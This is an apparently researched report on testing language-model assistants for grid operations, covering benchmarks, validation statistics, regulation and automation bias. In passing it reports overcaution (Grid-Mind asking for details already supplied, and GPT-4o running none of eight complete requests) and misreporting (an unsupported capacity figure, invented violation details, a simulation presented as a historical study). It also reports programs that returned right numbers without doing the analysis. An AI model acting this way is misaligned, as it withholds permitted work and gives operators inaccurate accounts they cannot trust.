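He recommends suspecting a fault in the test whenever every agent fails a task in the same way. Such a failure does not prove the test is wrong, since all three agents also failed a task on scheduling energy storage where the checker was right. The method is also less useful on harder tests, where capable agents often fail because the tasks are difficult. A utility would be safer having someone who did not write the checker solve a sample of cases with different software.

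### Programs that call a simulator

When a model has to write the program that runs the simulator, gaps in its knowledge of that software become another source of error. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, built PowerCodeBench, a set of 2,000 requests for the open-source simulator pandapower. A typical request is for a program that changes a transformer, disconnects a line, runs a power flow and reports the lowest voltage. The program passes if it runs and returns the right value.

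Without help, ten open models averaged 5.8%, and the best of four mid-priced commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, reached 24%. Most programs produced no result. Two engineers classified 100 failures and found that in nearly half, the program called a function or other item that doesn't exist in the software. In another 28, the program ran the wrong study, for example by omitting an analysis or using the wrong network.

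Carefully selected documentation helped a great deal. Wu and colleagues predicted which functions each request would need and gave the model short extracts about them, which raised the open models' average to 36.7%. An ordinary keyword search of the same documentation reached only 11%, even though its prompts were almost three times as long. Up to three rounds of repair raised the average to 49.2%, and the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, reached 68.7%.

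In the repair tests, the system compared the value each program returned with the answer key and alerted the model if it was wrong. A control room might not have this help, although a utility could get a similar signal from a second solver or from measurements. Without the alerts, the average was 47%, so most of the improvement did not depend on them.

A model can recall a simulator's commands when asked and still get them wrong when writing a program. In a smaller trial with OpenDSS, a simulator for local networks, Qwen2.5-32B recalled 72 of 76 commands when asked about them one at a time, so the system gave it little documentation on them. But 17 of its 18 programs for control devices failed because they called commands that don't exist. All 18 ran after the researchers changed the system to supply the commands' names and formats anyway.

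### Errors in documents and databases

An assistant can fail to find the evidence it needs, but many errors occur after it has found it. *PowerBench*, by Wang and colleagues, tests agents on 24,939 synthetic maintenance documents and two years of hourly measurements from 761 devices. An agent is allowed 50 tool calls and five minutes per question, and every part of its answer must be right.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, got 85% right when it had to trace one device's condition after an inspection and 89% when it had to reapply fault rules to a past event, but only 48.7% when it had to compare several devices. According to the agents' logs, Kimi K3 retrieved about 68% of the evidence it needed for the comparisons but answered only 2.7% correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved 96% of the evidence for the inspection questions but got half of them wrong, so better search would help it little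 there. On the fault-rule questions, 81% of Qwen3.8-Max's tool calls returned errors.

A correct answer can also come with the wrong citation. Huang and colleagues asked 45 questions about British grid regulation, drawing on 27 documents with 6,347 pages. Their own agent and Claude Code, a general coding agent, answered every question correctly, but their agent cited 97% of the right evidence and Claude Code 86%. When the answer was a number in a single passage, Claude Code cited 62.5% of the right evidence. An operator who opened the wrong page would have to search for the number by hand. Three simpler systems searched once and then answered. The best of them got 89% of the answers right, and the other two got less than half. The company that sells the winning agent wrote the test, so an independent repeat would carry more weight.

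### Errors that remain

A solver can return a correct number for the wrong case. Suppose an operator asks for the highest line loading after the three-line network loses line A. The correct answer is 200 MW, on line B. An assistant that removed line B by mistake would also report 200 MW, but on line A. A test that graded only the number would mark this correct, but the operator might relieve the wrong line.

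Programs return the right number without performing the requested analysis often enough to affect published scores. Wu and colleagues examined programs that had returned the right number and estimated that 81.5% of those from their full system had performed the requested analysis. If that share held across all ten open models, their average score would fall from 49% to about 40%. Selected documentation also helped programs perform the requested analysis. In 170 cases where both the full system and plain trial-and-error repair produced the right number, the full system had performed the requested analysis 88% of the time and plain repair 66%.

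Huang and colleagues address the problem by replaying each agent's tool calls. An answer fully passes only if the number is right and the log shows that the agent ran the required study on the required network. They report that their own product scored highest on 519 tasks graded this way, many of them from PowerCodeBench. Developers of earlier agents, including Argonne's GridMind, mostly used their own task sets, so their results are hard to compare.

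The model can also choose the wrong tool, or none. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a system, separate from Argonne's, that assesses requests to connect to the grid. With DeepSeek-V3, it made the right choice about tools in 42 of 50 test requests. Many of the errors came from excessive caution, such as asking for details that the user had already given. In a smaller test, GPT-4o was so cautious that it ran none of the eight complete requests.

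A more dangerous error occurred during development, when DeepSeek-R1 was asked how much load one bus could take. It answered about 127 MW without running the tool for that calculation, but the verified limit was 3.9 MW. Shamseldein then changed the system so that ordinary software, rather than the model, recognises such questions and runs the tool. A later test of the safeguards was inconclusive, because the models used the tool every time on its eight capacity questions, even with the safeguards off.

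Finally, the model can misreport a correct result. Grid-Mind sometimes made up details of a violation when a user asked a follow-up question, although the true details were in its memory. It also described a simulation from earlier in the conversation as a historical study, which made the result look independently confirmed. In Trashchenkov's test, one agent reported a fault current a thousand times too small, possibly by confusing amperes with kiloamperes.

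Grid-Mind now adds a warning if an answer contains a specific figure and no analysis tool has run. But once any such tool has run, the system accepts every number in the answer. An assistant could simulate the loss of line C, correctly get a loading of 150 MW, and then report that figure as the loading after the loss of line A. To catch this error, the software would have to match each number in the answer to a specific solver result, including the outage, the line and the unit.

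## Why is it hard to validate an assistant for operating decisions?

A language-model assistant is hard to validate because engineers have no equation or complete specification to check its answers against, so they have to rely mostly on trials. About 300 correct answers in a row are enough to show that an assistant errs on fewer than one question in 100. Showing that it errs on fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 correct answers in a row, and emergencies, when an error would matter most, provide very few test questions.

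### How engineers validate conventional software

A power-flow program has a short specification. It must find the voltages at which the power entering every bus equals the power leaving it. Engineers can test any solution by putting it back into the power-balance equations. In the three-line network described earlier, the lines must deliver 300 MW to the city. If the program reported 150 MW on line B and 100 MW on line C after the loss of line A, the total would be 50 MW short, so an engineer would know the result was wrong without knowing the correct flows.

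Because the grid follows physical laws, engineers can also test a few cases and trust the ones in between. In the simplified calculation, line B always carries two-thirds of the city's demand after the loss of line A, so engineers can work out the result at 300 MW from the results at 280 and 320 MW. But an assistant that answers correctly at 280 and 320 MW may still get 300 MW wrong.

When a conventional program fails a test, a programmer can rerun the case, find the faulty line of code and confirm the repair. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) list the lack of discrete, deterministic code among the business risks of AI. They write that without such code, a trained model's output can be difficult or impossible to explain.

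Some control-room software also raises an alarm about its own errors. The state estimator, the part of the energy management system that works out the network's present condition, uses more meter readings than it strictly needs. Suppose the meters on lines A, B and C read 180, 120 and 60 MW. The reactances require equal flows on A and B and half as much on C, so the readings can't all be right. The estimator finds the flows that fit the readings best, which are about 147, 147 and 73 MW, and then calculates

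J = sum over all meters of (reading − fitted value)²/σ²

where σ is a meter's typical error. If σ is 5 MW, J is 80. Three sound meters would produce a J above 6 only about 5% of the time, so the estimator reports bad data. A further calculation shows that line A's reading is the most suspicious, and without it the other two agree perfectly. This test has a blind spot, since errors that agree with one another pass. If all three meters read 50% too high, J is zero.

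An assistant's answer contains no such surplus readings. Asking the question several times provides some redundancy, but all the answers come from the same model and can share the same mistake. Lybeck and colleagues tried comparing repeated answers automatically, but their method, like the BERTScore metric described earlier, can score sentences with opposite meanings as very similar.

### How many correct answers it takes

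Suppose an assistant has an error rate of p and every trial is independent. The chance that it gets n questions right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An assistant that answers 200 questions without a mistake could still have an error rate as high as 1.5%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. If its error rate were higher, it would answer all 200 correctly less than 5% of the time.

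The table shows how many answers are needed to rule out each of four error rates, and what each rate would mean in a control room that runs two shifts a day and where operators ask 50 questions per shift.

| Error rate | Answers needed, none wrong | Answers needed, one wrong | Chance of an error in a shift | Errors in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 99.5% | 3,650 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 39% | 365 |
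| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 5% | 37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 0.5% | 4 |

If an engineer needs ten minutes to grade an answer, 30,000 answers take 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work.

Engineers already use these four error rates for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to danger. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels for protective systems that rarely have to act. A system at the lowest level must fail less than once in every 10 times it is needed, and a system at the highest level less than once in every 10,000. The standard also prescribes methods for specifying, designing and reviewing the software, but a utility can't apply those methods to a model that another company trained.

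Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't replace such methods when the required failure rate is very low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA showed that confirming such a rate would take an impractical amount of testing. A common target for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

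Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a system's record is the only evidence, a system that has run without failure for some period has about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. By that reasoning, an assistant that has given 200 correct answers has about an even chance of making a mistake in the next 200. Knowing how a program works can justify better odds, but engineers know much less about how a language model reaches an answer.

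Many uses don't need such a low error rate. A rate just under 1% may be acceptable for procedure lookups, where operators can check the cited page. Walter and colleagues call PJM's manual review of some outage requests error-prone, and a utility could reasonably accept an assistant that made fewer mistakes than the reviewers. The utility would first have to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

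### Why real trials prove less

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the assistant stays the same. None of these assumptions holds in a control room.

A test of 200 questions might include ten about emergencies. If the assistant answers all 200 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate is 1.5% for the whole set but 26% for the emergency questions. If one question in 1,000 comes from an emergency, the control room in the table would need about eight years to collect 300 emergency questions from live use.

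Emergencies also differ from one another. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM directed the utility American Electric Power to disconnect some customers because further faults could have led to cascading outages. Walter and colleagues report that the emergency involved 16 transmission outages, ten contingencies and several overloaded or threatened parts of the network. PJM's tools and procedures were designed for one contingency and one constraint at a time. Testing an assistant on ordinary single outages would have revealed little about how it would perform in that storm. Engineers can simulate harder cases, but the results apply only to the kinds of emergency they thought of.

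Even in normal conditions, the measured error rate depends on the mix of questions. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of procedure lookups and 20% of network studies wrong. A test with nine lookups for every study gives an error rate of 2.9%. If a storm leads operators to ask for equal numbers of each, the rate rises to 10.5%, although the assistant is no worse at either task. Changes in the grid also matter. In PJM's area, average weekday peak demand fell by 10.4% between March and May 2020 because of pandemic restrictions, which made earlier data a poorer guide for any model.

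An upper bound applies only to the version that engineers tested. Collecting 30,000 answers at 100 questions a day takes about ten months. If the vendor updates the model more often than that, engineers never collect 30,000 answers from any one version.

A gradual decline in performance is harder to notice than an update. Walter and colleagues say it can be difficult to tell when performance has dropped far enough to justify switching to a backup system or retraining the model. For example, if an assistant's error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, engineers would have to grade about 900 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the assistant gave about 100 answers a day and they graded one in ten, this would take three months.

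Errors also cluster, because many answers can depend on the same outdated procedure or the same gap in the network data. If a test has groups of m related questions, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group go together (0 for no connection, 1 for identical results), the test is worth only

effective number of trials = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 200 test questions come in groups of ten and the correlation between errors within a group (ρ) is 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 36 independent questions. If the assistant then makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is about 8%, instead of the 1.5% it would be with 200 independent questions.

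Clustering also concentrates errors in fewer shifts. If errors always came in batches of five, an error rate of 1% would affect about 10% of shifts instead of 39%, but each affected shift would have at least five wrong answers. A shift with a missing document or a failed data link could easily be one of these.

### Test the whole assistant, or check each answer?

Some engineers would respond to these problems by running larger and better trials of the whole assistant. The alternative is to use the assistant only for answers that independent software can check, and to check each one before anyone acts on it.

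Validating a program that checks each answer takes much less evidence than validating the whole system. Suppose an assistant proposes a faulty redispatch plan 5% of the time, and a power-flow program fails to reject 2% of the faulty plans. Then one plan in 1,000 is both faulty and approved. To demonstrate that rate by testing the whole system, engineers would need about 3,000 plans with no faulty plan approved. To show that the power-flow program misses fewer than 2% of faulty plans, they need only about 150 faulty plans, and the program must reject them all. They can create these plans deliberately, including plans for emergencies, instead of waiting for the assistant to make mistakes. Updating the assistant's model doesn't change the power-flow program, but the new version may make kinds of mistakes that the 150 plans did not include.

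The checker has to fail for different reasons than the assistant does. A second language model may have learned from much of the same text and make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli raised this problem with backup programs, arguing that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at very low failure rates. A power-flow program is a better choice because it works from equations, but it shares the assistant's errors if both use the same outdated network model. The checker's own code can also be wrong, as it was in Trashchenkov's benchmark.

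After the 2022 storm, PJM's researchers developed a method that calculates how much demand to disconnect to relieve several constraints together, and uses machine learning to suggest alternative sets of local circuits. The plans are easy to check and the method passed its tests, but internal discussion at PJM suggested that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it to a utility.

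Checking each answer doesn't work when no program can calculate the correct one. A power flow calculation, for example, can't be used to determine what the writer of an outage request meant. PJM tried several machine-learning methods to find which of the outage requests mentioned above involved switching on new equipment. The information was in free text, and requests from different companies needed different preparation. The best method offered a reasonable balance between missed cases and false alarms, but the process was too complex to put into service, and PJM left the decision to people.

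Automated checks of alarm summaries have a similar weakness. Software can confirm that every alarm in a summary appears in the original list and that the summary includes every high-priority alarm. But a low-priority alarm about a substation's backup battery may become the most important one if the substation has just lost its main supply. To detect that a summary left it out, the software would need to assess the situation at least as well as the assistant is supposed to.

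Checking an assistant's list of dangerous outages for omissions requires a study of every possible outage. If operators can run that study, they can use its results directly instead of the assistant's list. But the study may take too long for double outages on a large network, and then no program can confirm that the list is complete.

Missing context can make a correct answer unsafe. Lybeck and colleagues asked their assistant three times, in different words, how stress affects the time nuclear plant operators take to complete an action. All three answers said that stress slows operators down, which is often true, but none mentioned that some kinds of acute stress make people act faster and commit more errors. A program that compared the answers would have found broad agreement, and one that checked each statement against a textbook might have approved them all.

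It makes sense to use both methods, but for different tasks. A utility can check every proposed setting, switching plan or line loading with conventional software, and reserve its trials for lookups and summaries, where an error rate of around 1% may be tolerable and a few hundred representative questions can be enough to support that figure. Neither method works for some uses, such as summarising alarms during a major disturbance. Such events are too rare to establish the assistant's error rate, and no program can confirm that the summary is complete, so operators need to keep working from the alarm list itself.

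### What NERC, CIGRE and government agencies ask for

No binding rule in North America appears to set an acceptable error rate for an assistant. NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards are mandatory, but according to a commentary on the industry site Energy Central, they neither endorse nor prohibit AI because NERC drafted nearly all of them before generative AI became important. They still apply to any system with access to critical grid equipment. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) points out that the standards' change-control rules may be hard to meet if a model changes often. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* notes that a vendor's update can also alter a tool's behaviour without changing anything in the configuration record that the standards require.

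Mondaq reports that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations, so none had set an accuracy requirement for it. Arizona's commission had asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October 2026.

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is advisory, and the American Public Power Association summarises it as a guide to the questions decision-makers should ask about a product. NERC calls adverse events in real-time operations "intolerable" and attributes many early failures of new technology to too little attention to how people and systems work together. It wants operators to be able to question a system's accuracy during design, testing and operation.

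The white paper also warns that current AI does not work outside the domain of its training. Its example is a solar forecasting model, which should not be used to predict wind generation. That boundary is obvious for a forecasting model, but an assistant accepts any question an operator types, so the utility has to set the boundary itself by listing the types of question it has tested and blocking the rest or marking them as untested.

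CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* covers a wider range of systems. A working group surveyed 109 participants, including 58 system operators, from 26 countries and studied five uses, including congestion management and an assistant for alarms and reporting. The group warns that less human oversight can weaken an organisation's understanding of how AI affects its operations. The survey ended in early 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT, so it describes older kinds of machine learning better than language-model assistants.

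Nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), give the most specific advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), their voluntary guidance on AI in systems that control physical equipment. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because AI can be unreliable and can make up plausible data. By safety they mean protection from physical harm to people or property. That clearly covers a switching order that could energise a line while a crew is working on it. A study of next month's outages is a less clear case, and utilities will have to decide which tasks count as safety decisions.

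For other uses, the agencies recommend testing in stages. Operators should start on equipment built for testing, move to more realistic systems that are separate from live operations, and only then continue testing in production. They should identify the conditions in which the AI fails, log its inputs and outputs, and set performance thresholds below which they return to conventional systems. The agencies also want vendors to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice. A utility should first ask whether an established tool would do the job.

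The agencies also tell operators to compare false alarms with the number of real problems, which can change how reliable a product appears. Suppose an assistant reviews 700 outage requests a day and seven contain a real conflict. If it catches 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other requests, it produces about 41 flags a day, only six of them real. A vendor could truthfully say the assistant handles about 95% of requests correctly, even though reviewers would find 85% of its flags mistaken.

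CISA and its partners do not say how many tests are "sufficient" before a system goes into production. Their worked example, a hypothetical AI system that predicts generator failures, has numerical targets for benefits, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but its only requirement for errors is that false alarms be "rare". The agencies acknowledge that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that current technical standards for AI mostly cover office and business computing.

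EPRI's SAFERai.power project may supply some of what is missing. T&D World reports that the project's framework will describe failure modes, levels of autonomy and tiers of use, so that a lookup tool can be given a lighter assessment than a system that recommends switching. If the project also sets a maximum error rate for each tier, utilities could calculate how many questions they need to test an assistant before buying it.

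## Do people catch the assistant's errors?

People catch some of an assistant's errors but miss many others, so giving a human the final decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In a 2025 trial, doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI scored 14 percentage points lower when half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors than when none did. There appears to be no comparable experiment with grid operators.

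Work in this field almost always comes with an assurance that a human decides. CAISO's reviewers keep the final say over outage requests, and eGridGPT's designers left every action to the operator. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) write in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* that human oversight "will be crucial". GridOptions, a decision tool at the Dutch and German grid operator TenneT, works only in a mode that *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls "AI-assisted full human control".

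Users say the same about themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee family doctors in Germany, one trainee said of an AI's answer, "I just need to have seen it, but I make the decision." Three of the trainees admitted to a case in which the output had nearly swayed them. Having the authority to reject a wrong answer helps only if the person notices the error.

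### How many errors get past the operator

The number of errors that reach the grid depends on the assistant and the operator together:

undetected error rate = assistant's error rate × share of errors the operator misses

If an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong and the operator catches 90% of those errors, 1% of all answers are wrong and undetected. If a more accurate assistant gets 2% wrong but the operator catches half of those errors, the share of undetected errors is also 1%. In a control room that asks 100 questions a day, about one error a day would go undetected with either assistant.

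The catch rate could fall this far even if the operator stayed just as attentive. Suppose the first assistant makes ten errors in 100 answers. Eight are obvious, such as a voltage of 4,000 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt line, and two are plausible, such as a loading of 150 MW when the correct figure is 200 MW. The operator catches all eight obvious errors and one of the plausible ones. If the vendor's next version eliminates the obvious errors, the error rate drops from 10% to 2% and the catch rate drops from 90% to 50%. The operator still accepts one wrong answer per 100.

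The improvement would also give the operator good reason to trust the assistant more. If she then checked less carefully and caught only a quarter of the plausible errors, the rate of undetected errors would rise to 1.5%, and the control room would make worse decisions despite using a more accurate assistant.

### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and distinguishes two overlapping effects. Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, and it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the system for their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

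Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when an operator opens the wrong breaker because the assistant recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as when an operator overlooks an important alarm that the assistant's summary left out. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. They studied the first failure after a long run of correct results, as an operator would face if an assistant failed after months of good performance.

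Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person at the desk may not prevent it.

*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) gives a second-hand account of early experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed 55% of the events it failed to report and followed its wrong advice nearly every time.

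### The 2003 blackout

Grid operators in North America have also relied on tools that had failed silently. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to Ohio. The alarm software of FirstEnergy, a utility there, stopped working shortly after 14:14, and the operators' screens showed no sign of the failure.

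Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345-kilovolt lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, and no alarm appeared. Operators at neighbouring companies phoned FirstEnergy about trouble on its lines, but its staff had no alarms to match the reports and did not realise until about 15:42 that the alarm system was down. MISO, the reliability coordinator for the area, couldn't make up for the missing alarms because an engineer there had switched off the automatic runs of the state estimator while he fixed a data problem and then forgotten to switch them back on. Shortly after 16:05 another major line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

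FirstEnergy's operators made an omission error when they took the absence of alarms to mean that there were no faults. Complacency does not fully explain the error, since even an attentive operator could not have learned of the line losses from a failed alarm screen. The phone calls were the operators' best chance to notice the losses, but the operators trusted the screen too much.

Engineers can detect a failed alarm system by having it send a regular test signal. Such a signal would not reveal that a language-model assistant had omitted one of 300 alarms, because its summary would still look complete and well written.

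### Doctors given wrong advice

Most of the recent experiments with professionals come from medicine. The one closest to an operator's situation took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In their protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned errors that would be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

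Forty-four doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The doctors didn't have to use the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right fell by 18.3 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss in those cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

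The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better without an assistant. It was also small, and half of the cases contained planted errors, a far higher rate than an operator should see in a product fit for use. Frequent errors might make people suspicious, and if so, the doctors would have missed a larger share of the errors had there been fewer.

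Experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
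|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions did not come from a language model and included no argument for the radiologists to check. Even so, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by more than a third when the suggestion was wrong.

Some people who give the same wrong answer as an assistant would have made that mistake anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares consultations in which doctors saw an AI's wrong suggestion with consultations in which the system generated one but hid it. The doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they saw it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant. If operators and an assistant tend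 to find the same cases difficult, operators will be poor at catching the assistant's errors in those cases, even without automation bias.

Asking people how much they trust a tool doesn't reveal how often they will follow its mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classed some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most doctors gave those patients more doses, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought it was. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

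### How people judge an answer's accuracy

People who can't check an answer directly have to judge it by its wording, and they do this badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The 301 participants in the two main experiments tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

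Participants also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the text didn't convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether an answer was correct. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. In a control room, everything in a paragraph on reactances and parallel paths could be true, and the operator still couldn't tell from it whether the assistant had studied the loss of the right line.

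Plain expressions of doubt, such as opening with "I am not sure", lowered participants' confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the right one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

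The participants were members of the public answering questions outside their expertise, using models that developers have since replaced. Operators know far more about their own network. They are most like the participants when they ask about something unfamiliar, such as a neighbouring utility's equipment or a procedure they rarely use, which is also when they have good reason to consult an assistant.

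People can be confident in wrong judgments even when they have source passages to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true using retrieved passages, a model's explanation, or both. When they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was higher with retrieved passages than with an explanation alone.

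An independent warning may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with errors planted in the advice for three. One group also saw the model's usual benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which averaged the ratings of three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so either may account for the gain. The light could still be green for a wrong answer if all three models made the same mistake.

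### When people do better with an assistant

An assistant that makes mistakes can still improve decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with advice from GPT-4. The advice included errors that GPT-4 had made itself. One group received a single diagnosis, another a ranked list of five, and a third a diagnosis with its step-by-step reasoning.

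| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy (first choice) | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. The radiologists had the scans in front of them and the training to compare each step with what they saw. The ranked lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step answers, yet radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when they received a list. The result therefore need not contradict Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations only raised confidence.

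Part of the gain may have come from better advice rather than from people checking the advice better, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues considered only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the benefit of step-by-step explanations was no longer significant.

Whether an assistant helps on average depends on how often it is wrong and how strongly its advice affects people. Let G be the number of percentage points a person gains from right advice, compared with working alone, and L the number lost from wrong advice. The assistant improves average accuracy if

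assistant's error rate < G/(G + L)

Suppose an operator is right 85% of the time alone, 95% with right advice and 45% with wrong advice. Right advice then adds 10 percentage points (G) and wrong advice removes 40 (L), so the break-even error rate is 20%. The operator would be right 90% of the time with an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, but only 80% of the time with one that is wrong 30% of the time, which is worse than working alone.

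The Pakistani trial estimates G + L at about 28 points but can't separate the two, so it doesn't settle whether the doctors needed the assistant. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, so a utility could reasonably reject an assistant that passed this test if it prevented many minor lookup errors but caused a few false-safe conclusions.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 doctors in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. An operator who distrusts every answer avoids automation bias but also gets no benefit from the assistant.

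Experts doing their usual work seem less prone to automation bias than the early experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of those nine studies paid online workers to do tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when specialists did a realistic version of their own job, as they did in all four studies that didn't find it. The nurse-dominant pilot study cites similar results for 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and followed it more often when it was right.

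Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed an error.

The doctors in the Pakistani trial were also specialists doing familiar work, and they still lost 14 points. The most likely explanation is that the assistant's errors were plausible and the doctors had no quick way to test them. Expertise helps most when people can easily get the evidence needed to refute a wrong answer.

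### What is known about control rooms

Research has barely begun to test whether grid operators catch an assistant's errors. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, describe a pilot study in PNNL's replica of a control room. The tool, a neural network rather than a language model, recommended actions to keep a 118-bus network within its limits. The single participant worked through seven scenarios, each once with the tool and once without, and could ignore its recommendations.

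The researchers estimated the participant's mental workload from variation in the time between heartbeats, which falls as workload rises. Workload was higher with the tool in three of the six scenarios they could analyse and lower in one. The participant solved the seventh from memory, too quickly to provide enough data. One person's results prove little, but a tool that adds to an operator's workload could encourage complacency, which occurs when tasks compete for attention. The researchers didn't plant wrong recommendations to see whether the participant would catch them.

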